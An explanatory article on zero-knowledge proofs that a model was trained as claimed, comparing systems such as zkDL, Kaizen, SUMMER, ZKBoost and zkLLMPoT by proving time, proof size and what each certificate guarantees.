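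Both sides are sums, so the trainer can prove the equation with sumcheck. The work required depends on the number of lookups and the size of the table. A table covering every 16-bit input has 65,536 rows, but one covering every 32-bit input would have more than four billion, so systems usually split long numbers into pieces. Lookups also work for truncation, with a table of all permitted remainders. In *zkLLMPoT*, the auditor computes the public tables herself, so the trainer cannot insert a false row.

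### What the backward pass adds

Running a model on data is called the forward pass. Training also needs a backward pass, which works back from the error through the layers and computes the gradient for each weight. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, set out the equations for a network in which every unit of a layer is connected to every unit of the next. For one layer, they amount to

Z = A · W
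G_W = Aᵀ · G_Z
G_A = G_Z · Wᵀ

A is the layer's input, W its weights and Z its output. G_Z is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output, and the superscript T swaps the rows and columns of a matrix. The first equation is the forward pass. The second gives G_W, the gradient used to update the weights, and the third gives the gradient passed back to the previous layer. In the update worked by hand, A is 3, W is 2 and Z is 6. G_Z is the error, −3, so G_W is 3 × (−3) = −9, as before.

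A training step needs about three matrix products per layer, compared with one for a prediction. The first layer needs only two because training doesn't need a gradient for the input data. The trainer must also prove that the gradient passed through each ReLU correctly, that every truncation was correct, and that the weights changed by the gradient times the learning rate. The forward and backward passes must use the same activations A and weights W. Otherwise, the trainer could compute the gradients for a different batch of data.

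The trainer has to keep all these intermediate values for the proof, and they take up far more space than the model. Xia and colleagues report that proving one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion weights took about 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total. The proof could run on a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory only because the software handled one layer at a time.

Two systems from 2023 show how these techniques work together. Both are early results on small models. Later systems have proved single fine-tuning steps on language models with up to 13 billion weights.

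### Garg and colleagues: simulating many parties

Garg and colleagues combined two existing kinds of proof, succinct proofs and MPC-in-the-head, to prove the training of a logistic regression on a realistic amount of data. Succinct proofs are short, but they take at least a thousand times as long to produce as the training itself and usually need the whole calculation in memory. An earlier system of this kind ran out of memory on a linear model with only 2,000 records. MPC-in-the-head proofs are much quicker to produce and handle truncation well, but they are as large as the calculation.

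MPC is the multi-party computation mentioned earlier, but here the trainer simulates all the parties itself. It splits its data into shares, has the simulated parties train the model together, and commits to everything each party saw. The verifier then picks some parties at random, and the trainer reveals what they saw. The verifier accepts if those parties followed the rules and their messages match.

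The shares hide the data because each one is a point on a random curve. To share the number 200, for instance, the trainer could draw a random line that passes through 200 at X = 0 and give each party another point on it. No party can work out anything about the 200 from its own point, but any two can find it by combining theirs. Garg and colleagues use curves of a higher degree, so that many parties can reveal their shares safely, and pack 64 secret numbers into each curve.

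The trainer simulates 512 parties, and the verifier can open about 64 of them. To change the result unnoticed, the trainer would have to falsify what about half of the parties saw, so each opened party has roughly an even chance of exposing the fraud. By the paper's formula, the chance that all the openings miss it is about 1 in 2^64. That is low enough if a live verifier picks the parties. If the trainer derives the choice from a hash, it can retry in private until the selection misses the falsified parties, and cryptographers normally want such an attack to take more than 2^64 attempts.

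The imaginary parties can truncate a number without learning it. Suppose they hold shares of 60,903 and want to drop the last two digits. They also hold shares of a random mask, say 751,245, and of its last two digits, 45. They add the mask to the secret number and publish the result, 812,148, which ends in 48. Then they compute

(60,903 + 45 − 48) / 100 = 609

on their shares. If the mask had ended in 98, the answer would have been 610. The method rounds up at random, in this case three times in a hundred. The trainer supplies the masks and so has some influence over the rounding, because its range proofs show only that the masks are of the right size. The masks must also be much larger than the numbers they hide, which is why Garg and colleagues need a field of 128 bits.

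The proof would still be impractically large if the trainer sent even an eighth of the parties' shares of the training data, which are by far the largest part of what the parties see. The trainer therefore withholds these shares and uses sumcheck to prove that each opened party did its additions and multiplications correctly. It reveals only the smaller messages that the verifier needs to check truncation and the activation function, so the proof grows with the number of records but hardly at all with the number of facts in each record.

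The trainer must also prove that it prepared the shares honestly. Training uses the table of data row by row for the predictions and column by column for the gradients, so the trainer shares it in both layouts and must show that the two contain the same numbers. This proof uses random lists, much like the check of a matrix product.

Garg and colleagues tested the system on 262,144 records with 1,024 features each, about 4 gigabytes of data. They used a single processor thread on a machine with 512 gigabytes of memory, though they say a better implementation could run on a laptop.

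| Phase | Proving time | Checking time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online (the training itself) | 518 s | 24 s | 196 MB |
| Data checks | 3,690 s | 2.5 s | 5.3 MB |
| Offline (random masks) | not measured | not measured | under 140 MB, estimated |

The whole proof is under 350 megabytes, less than a tenth the size of the data. It covers one pass through the records in 256 batches, so online proving takes about two seconds per update. The data checks take much longer, but the trainer can reuse them to train another model on the same data.

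Ordinary training on this dataset takes about 1 second. The online phase is about 518 times slower, or about 4,200 times slower with the data checks. Much of this slowdown comes from the arithmetic, since training in the 128-bit field takes about 11.5 seconds even without truncation or the activation function. The online phase is about 45 times slower than that, or 366 times with the data checks. These figures exclude the offline phase, so the total slowdown is higher in every case. Garg and colleagues did not build that phase and only estimated the size of its proof.

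The verifier needs about 26 seconds to check the proof. For a model this small, she could repeat the training faster if she had the data, so the proof keeps the data private but doesn't save her any work.

### zkDL: proving all the layers at once

Sun and colleagues extended proofs of training to neural networks with millions of weights. Their system, zkDL, handles ReLU exactly, without replacing it with a simpler function.

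For each number that enters a ReLU, the trainer commits to its bits. The lowest bits are the part that truncation removes, the rest give the truncated number Z′, and the top bit, s, is 1 if the number is negative. The trainer does the same for the gradient that arrives on the way back, which becomes G_A′ after truncation. It then proves that

A = (1 − s) · Z′
G_Z = (1 − s) · G_A′

If Z′ is 6, then s is 0, and both the number and its gradient pass through. If Z′ is −3, then s is 1 and both become zero. The trainer commits to s once and uses it in both directions, so it cannot treat a unit as active in the forward pass and inactive in the backward pass. These equations use only multiplication and subtraction, so sumcheck can prove them for all units in the network together.

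Committing to all these bits takes a lot of computation, but it lets the trainer prove each layer separately and in any order. Normally, a sumcheck proof works through a network one layer at a time, because the claim about each layer comes from the proof of the next. In zkDL, the commitments already fix the numbers on both sides of every ReLU, so one layer's proof doesn't depend on another's. The trainer stacks the matrices from all the similar layers into one large block and proves all their products with a single sumcheck. Several training steps can go into the same block.

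Sun and colleagues tested zkDL on a network with eight hidden layers and just over 10 million weights. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, in batches of 64, and ran the proofs on one A100 graphics processor. These are the average costs per training step:

| How the trainer proves the steps | Proving time | Checking time | Proof and commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer at a time | 49 s | 46 s | 835 kB |
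| One whole step at a time | 6.2 s | 6.3 s | 282 kB |
| 4 steps together | 1.9 s | 1.9 s | 123 kB |
| 16 steps together | 0.84 s | 0.84 s | 62 kB |
| 1,024 steps together | 0.86 s | 0.19 s | 8.7 kB |

The paper's figure of less than a second per update is an average over at least 16 steps. Proving a single step on its own would take 6.2 seconds. Beyond 16 steps the average stops falling, because the graphics processor runs out of memory and has to move data in and out. The trainer must also keep the intermediate values of all the steps until the proof is finished.

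For up to 16 steps, checking a proof takes as long as producing it, which is unusual for proofs of this kind. Sun and colleagues attribute the slow checking to their verification procedure, which runs mostly in sequence and makes poor use of a graphics processor.

The test network was also simpler than those people normally use for images. It had no convolutions, the operations that detect the same pattern anywhere in a picture, and Sun and colleagues trained it with a squared error like the one in the hand-worked update. At 0.84 seconds per step, proving one pass through the 50,000 training images would take about 11 minutes. With 16 steps in each proof, the verifier would receive 49 proofs.

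## How are the proofs of many steps joined, and what do they cost?

To prove a whole training run, a trainer must prove thousands of updates and show that each one starts from the state the previous one produced. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of work that combines cryptography and machine learning, lists this among the reasons why training is much harder to prove than a single prediction.

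In the hand-worked example, one update moved the weight from 2 to 2.9. A second update on the same record has an error of −0.3 and a gradient of −0.9, so it moves the weight to 2.99. If the trainer proves the two updates separately, both proofs can be valid even if the second update started from 5 instead of 2.9, perhaps because the trainer swapped in a weight from someone else's model. The verifier therefore has to check that the commitment to the weights at the end of each step is the same string as the commitment to the weights at the start of the next.

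This method is sound, but it can produce a lot of proof data. When zkDL proves one whole step at a time, each proof is 282 kilobytes and takes 6.3 seconds to check. For 10,000 steps, the verifier would receive 2.8 gigabytes of proofs and spend 17.5 hours checking them.

### A proof about a proof

Recursion replaces the proofs of the individual steps with a single proof. Checking a proof is itself a calculation, so the trainer can prove that the check succeeded. Let C₀ be the commitment to the initial weights, C₁ the commitment to the weights after the first step, and so on.

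1. The trainer carries out step 1 and produces a proof, π₁, that the weights in C₁ follow from those in C₀.
2. The trainer carries out step 2 and produces π₂, which proves both that C₂ follows from C₁ and that π₁ is a valid proof for C₁. The trainer can now delete π₁.
3. At every later step t, the trainer proves that C_t follows from C_{t−1} and that

Verify(C_{t−1}, π_{t−1}) = 1

After 10,000 steps, the verifier receives only the last proof. If it is valid, then step 10,000 was correct and the trainer had a valid proof for the first 9,999 steps. That earlier proof covered step 9,999 and the proof before it, and so on back to C₀. Cryptographers call this incrementally verifiable computation (IVC). The last proof is no longer than the second, because each covers one training step and one check of the previous proof. The statement must also include a step counter so that the trainer cannot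 use the batches in the wrong order.

The earlier proofs and commitments become part of the witness, and the verifier never sees them. To hide a false step, the trainer would need a false proof that passes the check inside the next proof. A long run gives the trainer more chances to find one, but the overall chance stays very small. If the chance of success at each step is 1 in 2^100, the chance over 10,000 steps is roughly 1 in 2^87.

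The trainer now has to prove every check in field arithmetic, which is difficult. Without a live verifier, the random points in a proof come from a hash, so the trainer must prove that it computed the hash correctly. Standard hash functions shuffle individual bits, and these operations are as awkward in a finite field as truncation. The checks also involve opening polynomial commitments, which can require long calculations that are poorly suited to the field. In a general-purpose proof system, proving the checks can take more work than proving the training step.

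### Kaizen

Kaizen, the system in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, reduces the computation needed to prove a step and to join its proof to the others.

Kaizen proves each training step with GKR, a layer-by-layer form of sumcheck named after the initials of its inventors, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. It works like the chain of promises described earlier, but starts with a claim about the new weights. The claims pass back through the weight update, the backward pass and the forward pass until they concern only committed values: the old weights, the batch and any extra numbers the trainer supplied, such as the bits needed for truncation.

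This form of proof suits recursion because each round of sumcheck takes the verifier only a few additions and multiplications, and a list of 10 million weights needs only 24 rounds. The trainer can fairly easily prove the verifier's arithmetic within the next proof.

Each step ends with claims about the value of a committed polynomial at a random point, and proving that every such claim was checked would take a lot of computation. Kaizen uses polynomial commitments that let the trainer aggregate several claims into one.

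For example, the line for the table with the weights 3 and 5 has the value 23 at X = 10. Suppose the next step leaves a claim that the line for a table with the weights 4 and 6 has the value 24 at the same point. The verifier picks a random multiplier, say 7, and the trainer adds seven times the second table to the first, which gives (31, 47). The line for this combined table is 31 + 16X, which equals 191 at X = 10. The two original claims give the same total, 23 + 7 × 24 = 191, so a single opening confirms both.

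If the trainer had claimed 25 for the second table, the predicted total would have been 198, and the check would have failed. Two false claims could cancel out, but only for one value of the multiplier. With additive commitments such as Pedersen's, anyone can compute the commitment to the combined table from the commitments to the two original tables. The trainer can therefore carry one combined claim from step to step and open it at the end. Each recursive proof only has to show that the trainer combined the claims correctly. Real schemes must also merge claims about different points.

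The main test used VGG-11, an image-recognition network with eleven layers of weights, most of them convolutions. The version in the test had about 10 million weights, and each iteration trained on a batch of 16 images. Two sets of results are in circulation:

| Version | Proving time per iteration | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, February 2024 | 22 minutes | 1.36 MB | 103 ms |
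| Conference paper, October 2024 | 882 seconds (just under 15 minutes) | 1.63 MB | 130 ms |

The second row comes from *zkLLMPoT*, which quotes the figures reported in the conference paper. These figures are why later authors usually write that Kaizen takes 15 minutes, and the calculations below use them. *zkLLMPoT* also lists 218 seconds for commitments, separate from the proving time. If the trainer has to do both at every iteration, the total is a little over 18 minutes per iteration.

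According to the preprint, Kaizen was 43 times faster than generic recursive proofs and needed at least 224 times less memory. The generic method would thus have taken almost 16 hours per iteration. That baseline is so slow that even these large improvements don't mean proving takes little compute compared with training.

In Kaizen, the trainer spends about 15 minutes proving each iteration, but the verifier's work stays the same however long the training lasts. Balan and colleagues describe Kaizen as spreading the work of proving over many iterations, which could wrongly suggest that the trainer spends less time on each one as training goes on.

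### SUMMER

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary, called the hidden state. It uses the same weights at every position, which complicates a proof of its training. In *SUMMER*, Li and Fan (2025) present what they call the first complete proof of training for such networks, covering the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight updates.

A tiny network without an activation function shows what the trainer has to prove. Let h be the hidden state, x the input and w the single weight:

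h₁ = w·h₀ + x₁
h₂ = w·h₁ + x₂

With w = 2, h₀ = 1, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the hidden state is first 3 and then 6. The weight w affects the final value in two ways. It multiplies h₁ in the second line, which contributes 3 to the slope, and it also affects h₁ itself, which contributes 2 × 1 = 2. The slope is therefore 5. A trainer who left out the contribution from the first position would get 3 and change the weight by the wrong amount.

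For a long text, the trainer must add up a contribution from every position, a procedure called backpropagation through time, and prove that the weight was the same at each one. Li and Fan prove the arithmetic of this procedure with sumcheck. They use lookup tables for tanh, a smooth function that keeps the hidden state between −1 and 1, and for softmax, which turns scores into probabilities.

SUMMER combines the commitments and proofs from each training step with Merkle trees. A Merkle root commits to the proofs but doesn't show that they are valid, so SUMMER also applies recursion to both the sumchecks and the lookups. This produces one final commitment and one short proof, whose size and checking time don't depend on the number of iterations.

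Li and Fan tested SUMMER on a 12-million-weight network that reads text character by character. Proving took 70.1 seconds per iteration, which was 8.5 times faster than their IVC baseline, and used 11.6 times less memory than that baseline. The proof is 165 kilobytes, and the verifier can check it in 20 milliseconds.

The proving time is less than a twelfth of Kaizen's, but this does not show that Li and Fan's method is itself twelve times faster, because the two tests used different kinds of network. A convolution applies the same weights all over an image, so VGG-11 does a great deal of arithmetic for each weight it contains. The amount of arithmetic a recurrent network does depends heavily on the length of the text.

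### Stacking steps instead of chaining them

In zkDL, by Sun and colleagues, the trainer joins training steps by stacking them in one block, and extra rounds of sumcheck reduce the block to the size of a single step. Each extra round halves the number of steps, so a block of 1,024 steps needs ten. This method does not require proving that any earlier proof was valid.

Stacking lets a graphics processor work on all the steps in a block at once, whereas in a recursive chain, the proof for step 500 cannot be finished until the proof for step 499 exists. Stacking also removes the need to prove that earlier checks succeeded.

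But stacking uses a lot of memory, while a recursive trainer can delete most of the intermediate values after each step. In zkDL, the prover and verifier also agree on the number of steps beforehand, whereas a Kaizen trainer can stop after any iteration. The verifier still receives a series of proofs unless the whole run fits into one block.

An older approach is to prove only a sample of the steps. Peng and colleagues describe two examples, VeriML and zkMLaaS. In zkMLaaS, the trainer commits to the weights after every iteration. The client then picks some iterations at random, and the trainer must prove only those.

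Checking only a random sample of the steps saves a lot of work but gives a weaker guarantee. If the client checks 100 of 10,000 steps, the sample would miss every false step less than 1% of the time if the trainer cheated in 500 of them, but 99% of the time if the trainer cheated in only one. One false step is enough to replace the whole model, so sampling is better at catching a trainer who skips much of the work than one who swaps in different weights.

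### Costs compared

The table below lists the main systems that prove every training step. "Whole run" means that one proof covers any number of updates.

| System and model | Proving time per update | Memory | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues: logistic regression, about 1,000 weights | 2 s, plus about an hour of data checks per dataset | tested on a machine with 512 GB | under 350 MB for 256 updates | 26 s for 256 updates |
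| zkDL: simple image network, 10 million weights, 16 steps together | 0.84 s | about the limit of one A100 processor | 62 kB per update | 0.84 s per update |
| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues: MobileNet v2, 3.5 million weights | 328 s | – | 9 kB per update | 6 ms per update |
| Kaizen: VGG-11, 10 million weights | 882 s, plus 218 s for commitments | at least 224 times less than generic recursion (preprint) | 1.63 MB for the whole run | 130 ms for the whole run |
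| SUMMER: recurrent network, 12 million weights | 70 s | 11.6 times less than the IVC baseline | 165 kB for the whole run | 20 ms for the whole run |

The figures for Waiwitlikhit and colleagues come from *zkLLMPoT*. MobileNet v2 is an image network designed for phones.

Proofs have become much smaller and faster to check. With Kaizen or SUMMER, the verifier can check a run of any length in a fraction of a second. A lender could email such a proof to the regulator, who could check it on an ordinary laptop.

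Separate proofs can also be manageable without recursion if each one is small enough. At the sizes in the table, 10,000 proofs from Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' system would take up about 90 megabytes, and checking them would take a minute. Recursion still has the advantage of hiding the intermediate commitments, and it becomes more useful as the number of steps grows.

Memory use has also fallen, at least compared with generic recursion, by a factor of 224 in Kaizen and 11.6 in SUMMER. Ordinary training needs far less memory than either of the baselines used in these comparisons.

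Proving time is the main obstacle. Better methods have made each step faster to prove, but the trainer still has to prove every step, so a run that is twice as long takes twice as much work. *zkLLMPoT* reports that Confidential-DPproof, which proves that a trainer added enough random noise to protect the people in the data, took 100 hours for a model with only 41,000 weights. The proof is interactive, so the verifier had to stay online the whole time.

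Few papers convert these times into money. Balan and colleagues report that audits with Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' system cost from $108 for a copyright audit to $8,456 for a comprehensive counterfactual audit, which examines how a model would have behaved in other circumstances. A bank could easily afford this for an important model, though these audits covered small networks.

### A whole training run

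At 15 minutes per iteration, Kaizen would take about 104 days to prove 10,000 iterations. The commitments would add another 25 days if the trainer computes them each time. With the preprint's figure of 22 minutes per iteration, the total would be 153 days.

At 16 images per batch, the network would process 160,000 images, or just over three passes through the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, so this would not be an especially long training run.

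The same calculation gives 38 days for Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' MobileNet and 8 days for SUMMER. It gives only 2.3 hours for zkDL, but zkDL's network has no convolutions, and its trainer would have to send 625 separate proofs.

More machines could shorten the wait by proving different steps at the same time. The trainer would first complete the training in whole-number arithmetic and save the weights after every step. For 10 million weights at four bytes each, 10,000 saved copies would take up 400 gigabytes, which fits on one cheap disk. If the proof system allowed the trainer to join the proofs in pairs, then join the results in pairs, and so on, 14 rounds would join all 10,000. In principle, 100 machines could do most of Kaizen's 104 days of proving in about a day, but the trainer would have to pay for just as much computing. Kaizen adds each new step to the proof of all the earlier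 ones, so proving the steps in parallel would require a different way of joining them.

### Larger models

The networks in these proofs have hardly grown since 2023. zkDL and Kaizen each handled about 10 million weights, and SUMMER handled 12 million. The abstract for the first version of zkDL, announced by the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2023), described a larger network, with 16 layers and 200 million weights, and a proving time of less than a minute per step. The later version instead reports an 8-layer network with 10 million weights, so the earlier figure is weak evidence of what the system can do.

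As of 2026, no published system appears to have proved the full training of a much larger neural network. VeriLoRA has proved single steps for language models with up to 13 billion weights, but those steps train only small matrices added to the model. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue that proofs are possible for the largest training runs, but no one has yet demonstrated them near that scale.

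Most other work from 2026 avoids having to join proofs of many training steps. Melissaris and colleagues prove training in full, but for decision trees, which need no gradient steps through the layers of a network. Liu and Sharma consider step-by-step cryptographic proofs "usually too slow to be practical" and rerun a random sample of steps instead. *zkLLMPoT* proves only the finished model's score, so the computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on the number of training updates.

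## Can a model be certified without proving how it was trained?

An outcome certificate proves only that the weights have a given property, so for most properties a longer training run adds no computation to the proof. The trainer usually doesn't need to keep the intermediate weights, and can train in ordinary floating-point arithmetic and convert only the final model to whole numbers. How much the certificate reveals about the training depends on the property.

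### Proving that a model is close to the best one

For some simple models, the data and the loss determine a single best set of weights, the optimum. Tan, Gascón and colleagues, in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (2025), prove that the committed weights w lie within a small distance ε of the optimum w\*:

‖w − w\*‖ ≤ ε

Nobody knows w\* exactly, but the gradient limits how far away it can be. Picture the loss as a bowl. The slope is zero at the bottom, and suppose it rises by at least λ for every unit of distance from there. At a point where the slope is s, the bottom is then at most s/λ away. In symbols,

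‖w − w\*‖ ≤ ‖∇L(w)‖ / λ

where ∇L(w) is the gradient of the loss over the whole dataset. The trainer computes this gradient once, at the final weights, and proves that its size divided by λ is at most ε. To guarantee that the bowl is steep enough, the trainer adds a penalty of (λ/2)·‖w‖² to the loss. Many people do this anyway, because it discourages a model from fitting chance details of its training data.

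The earlier hand-worked model has one weight and one record, x = 3 and y = 9. With λ = 1, the loss is ½(3w − 9)² + ½w² and the gradient is 10w − 27, so the optimum is 2.7, compared with 3 without the penalty. At w = 2.9 the gradient is 2, and the trainer can prove only that the optimum is at most 2 away, although the real distance is 0.2. At w = 2.701 the gradient is 0.01, so the trainer can prove that the optimum is at most 0.01 away.

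The bound is ten times too large in both cases because the slope of this bowl rises by 10 per unit, while the proof relies only on the rise of 1 per unit that the penalty guarantees. A larger λ would tighten the bound but pull the optimum further from the best fit. Training for longer is usually better, since it takes little computation compared with proving.

Rounding could make the gradient look smaller than it is. Tan and colleagues therefore store each value as two whole numbers, a lower limit rounded down and an upper limit rounded up, and the trainer proves the bound for the upper limit. In their final tests on logistic regression, the proved distances from the optimum were between 0.0073 and 0.0084. Nearly all of that is the allowance for rounding and for approximating the function that turns scores into probabilities, and the models were actually much closer to the optimum.

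### What closeness guarantees

For logistic regression, a small distance between the weights means a small difference between the predictions:

|p − p\*| ≤ 0.25 · ‖x‖ · ε

Here p is the probability that the committed model gives for a person with features x, and p\* is the probability that the optimal model would give. If ‖x‖ is 6 and ε is 0.01, the two differ by at most 0.015. If the optimal model gives an applicant a 60% chance of default, the committed model gives between 58.5% and 61.5%. Applicants with very unusual features have a larger ‖x‖, so the guarantee is weaker for them.

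Tan and colleagues designed the method partly to stop trainers from picking a random seed that gives the results they want. To measure the problem, they trained logistic regressions with 1,000 different seeds on each of five datasets. Depending on the dataset, 1.5% to 13.5% of confident predictions (probabilities below 0.45 or above 0.55) flipped under at least one seed. A lender could therefore try seeds until one produced a model that rejected a particular applicant.

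A repeat of the test used 1,000 random models within 0.01 of the optimum. None reversed a confident prediction, but they reversed 10% to 16% of the uncertain ones, so a lender would keep some discretion over borderline applicants.

The danger from seeds also seems to depend on how far training has converged. Elsewhere in the paper, 1,000 models trained on one of the same datasets were all proven to be less than 0.00001 from the optimum. Models that close to one optimum could not differ on a confident prediction, so the seeds that caused reversals on that dataset must have produced models much further from it.

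### What the shortcut saves

Tan and colleagues compare their proof with one that covers 1,000 passes through the data. When they write the statement as operations on single bits, theirs is up to 246 times smaller for logistic regression and up to 370 times smaller for support vector machines, another simple classifier. When they count multiplications in a field instead, they estimate that theirs is only about 4 to 5 times smaller for logistic regression and 13 to 16 times smaller for support vector machines.

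Proving took 13 minutes for a dataset of about 30,000 people and 4.9 hours for one of 246,000 people with 121 features each. On the largest dataset, one party had to send 203 gigabytes to the other.

They estimate that the system of Garg and colleagues would need 145 hours to prove 1,000 passes over a dataset similar to the one that took 4.9 hours, or about 30 times as long. That is under nine minutes per pass, so proving every step would be faster for a run of fewer than about 34 passes. The comparison is rough because the two systems use different kinds of proof.

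### Why this does not work for most neural networks

The method requires a convex loss, which is shaped like a single bowl with no other dips or flat places. Besides the two models they tested, Tan and colleagues say it also works for linear regression and certain neural networks that mathematicians have rewritten as convex problems. They acknowledge that it does not apply to the networks Kaizen handles.

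The difficulty appears even in a tiny network that predicts u·v·x, with two weights in a row instead of one. For the record with x = 3 and y = 9, any pair of weights whose product is 3 fits perfectly, such as (1, 3) or (3, 1), so there is no single optimum to be close to. Adding the penalty does not solve the problem, because the gradient is still zero at u = v = 0. Changing either weight alone leaves the product at zero, and the penalty is flat there too. The formula would put this model at distance 0 from the optimum, although it predicts 0 where the right answer is 9. In a large network, a small gradient shows only that training has reached a flat place, which may be a good or a poor solution.

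### ZKBoost: checking the finished trees

The XGBoost proof by Melissaris and colleagues checks the finished trees instead of repeating the training. The check passes if and only if they are exactly the trees that training on the committed data would have produced, so it supports the same claim as a proof of every training step.

XGBoost builds each tree from the top. At every branch it tries all the questions it could ask about the borrowers, such as whether their debts are above average, picks the best one, splits the records accordingly and moves on to the two smaller groups. Hiding which records go where at each split would make this procedure very expensive to prove. The proof works from the bottom up instead:

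1. The trainer runs every record through the finished trees, noting which leaf it reaches in each tree and how its score changes.
2. For each leaf, the trainer adds up the gradients of the records there, along with their second derivatives, which measure how fast the gradients change. Adding the totals from neighbouring leaves gives the totals for the branch above, and so on up to the root.
3. From these totals, the trainer computes how useful every possible question would have been at each branch, and proves that the tree asks the best one.
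4. The trainer proves that the value stored at each leaf follows from the totals for that leaf.

The first step gives the scores that each tree started from, so the trainer can check all the trees at the same time, even though training had to build them one after another.

The usefulness of a question is called its gain:

gain = ½ · [ G_L²/(H_L + λ) + G_R²/(H_R + λ) − G²/(H + λ) ] − γ

G and H are the sums of the gradients and second derivatives at the branch, L and R are the two groups after the split, and λ and γ are public settings. Suppose four borrowers reach a branch, and the model so far gives each of them a 50% chance of default. The two who defaulted have gradients of −0.5, the two who repaid have gradients of 0.5, and all four second derivatives are 0.25. With λ = 1 and γ = 0, a question about debts that separates the defaulters from the others has a gain of ½ · (1/1.5 + 1/1.5 −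 0), or about 0.67. A question about age that puts one defaulter and one borrower who repaid in each group has a gain of 0. If the lender had inserted the age question by hand, the third step would fail.

A fixed rule chooses between questions with equal gains, so each dataset has only one correct result. Melissaris and colleagues point out that this makes seed-picking impossible.

The proof compares gains many times, and these comparisons need care in a finite field. If q is 2^61 − 1, for example, the number written as 61 ones in binary equals q, so it counts as zero. A cheating trainer could use this second way of writing zero to pass off a difference of zero as a negative number. Melissaris and colleagues add a check that rules this out.

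For 100 trees, the proof took 19 to 53 minutes on a single processor thread over a fast local network. It took 22 minutes for the dataset of 30,000 credit-card customers. The time grows in proportion to the number of trees, so longer training does make this proof slower. The proof is also interactive, so the lender would have to repeat it for every new regulator or customer, with 52 to 154 gigabytes of communication each time.

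### zkLLMPoT: the score of a hidden language model

A language model has no unique optimum, and no known shortcut reconstructs its training from the finished weights. *zkLLMPoT* therefore certifies only the committed model's score on a test. The protocol has six steps:

1. The auditor decides what to measure and which range of scores is acceptable. The trainer turns the model's architecture and this measure into a fixed set of equations.
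2. The trainer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test sequences and reveals them.
4. The trainer runs the model on the sequences, then commits to the score and to the intermediate results of every layer.
5. Starting from the score, the trainer proves one layer after another with sumcheck and lookups, back to the test text.
6. The auditor checks that the layers' proofs fit together and that every claim about the weights matches the commitment from step 2. She accepts if the score is in the agreed range.

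This order is known as commit-then-challenge. The auditor will need fresh text for the next model, because the trainer has now seen this test.

The standard measure is the loss that language models minimise in training. It is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens (words or parts of words), so a model that predicts the text better has a lower loss. For example, if the model gave the correct tokens in a three-token passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, their product is 0.1 and the loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3.

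The auditor can choose other measures without changing the rest of the proof. For a fairness check, she can compare the model's losses on texts about two groups. She can also check a single passage for memorisation, which an unusually low loss suggests.

Choosing the acceptable range takes some experience with similar models. *zkLLMPoT* cites earlier research in which further training on biomedical text lowered the loss on new biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99. An auditor checking a claim of medical training could use such figures to set a limit. A model that passed would be good at predicting medical text, but the auditor would not know which texts it was trained on or whether the trainer had permission to use them.

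The reported proving times are 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. These totals cover only the benchmarked operations, and nobody timed a complete proof. The researchers timed matrix products, softmax and other operations separately, on artificial data of the right dimensions, and added up the times according to how often each model uses each operation. For the larger models, they estimated some of the times from measured curves.

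Committing to the weights of the largest model would take about another half hour. The auditor can check the smaller proofs, which are 17 to 20 megabytes, in under half a second.

All these figures are for a single sequence of 512 tokens, or a few hundred words. An auditor would normally want a much larger test. At 50 seconds each, 1,000 sequences would take about 14 hours on one graphics processor, which is still feasible for an important model.

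The statement that *zkLLMPoT* proves does not include the private training data, although the name suggests a proof of training. Xia and colleagues class it as an audit rather than a proof of training. The *zkLLMPoT* paper's ethics statement warns against reading the certificate as a guarantee of the model's safety or provenance. The proof also concerns a whole-number copy of the weights, so the version customers use might behave slightly differently.

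### Looking for faults that a test would miss

A model can do well on a test and still contain a backdoor, because ordinary test data never trigger it. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, from June 2026, proposes certifying a different property. Researchers have found that models tend to do better on new data if small changes to their weights barely affect the loss. A model is called sharp if such changes raise its loss steeply.

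To compute directional sharpness, the trainer takes a small random batch of the training data and measures how much a small change to the weights in a bad direction would raise the loss. The trainer then adjusts the weights slightly, using a training method designed to find flat regions, and measures again on another batch. The result is how much the measurements fluctuate over five or ten rounds, and they should stay stable for a sound model.

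Small batches matter because faults can cancel out over the whole dataset. If one record has a gradient of 5 and another has a gradient of −5, their average is zero and the loss looks flat. A batch with only one of these records has a nonzero gradient, which reveals the problem.

In one experiment, the researchers poisoned 1% of a model's training images to create a backdoor. The model's test accuracy matched that of a clean model, but its directional sharpness was about 16 times as high. An older measure of sharpness differed by a factor of only 1.7. Mislabelled training data gave a smaller but still clear difference. Each of these tests compared just one sound model with one faulty one, but in an experiment with 1,152 models, directional sharpness tracked performance on new data better than older measures did.

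For the image network VGG-11, the paper estimates that proving this measure would take 89 minutes, compared with 118,671 hours, or more than 13 years, for proving 150 passes of training. Both estimates are extrapolated from Kaizen's published results.

The proof establishes only the value of the measure. The verifier has to test models of known quality to learn whether a low value indicates a good model and to set the threshold. According to the paper, no test based on the model and its training data can detect every possible deviation. The trainer computes the measure on the committed data, but a model trained on other data could also pass if it happened to be stable on the committed data.

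### Which questions each kind of proof can answer

The argument for outcome certificates is that buyers and regulators mostly care about how a model behaves. A hospital that buys a medical model wants correct answers, and a flawless training run can still produce a poor model. The case against them is that many disputes are about the training itself. A thief could commit to stolen weights and obtain a valid certificate of the model's test score. A rightsholder cannot tell from a good score whether the trainer used copyrighted books.

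The Massachusetts case against Earnest involved questions about both the model's effects and its training. A certified comparison of the model's results for different groups would address the complaint about unequal effects without proof of how it was trained. But test scores can't show whether the company trained the model on arbitrary human decisions, because models trained on different data may score the same.

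A step-by-step proof, such as the one in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, can enforce a rule about the data even when breaking that rule would not affect the score. Other proofs combine an outcome with a rule about training. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes Confidential-PROFITT, which proves that a hidden decision tree was trained under fairness constraints on hidden data.

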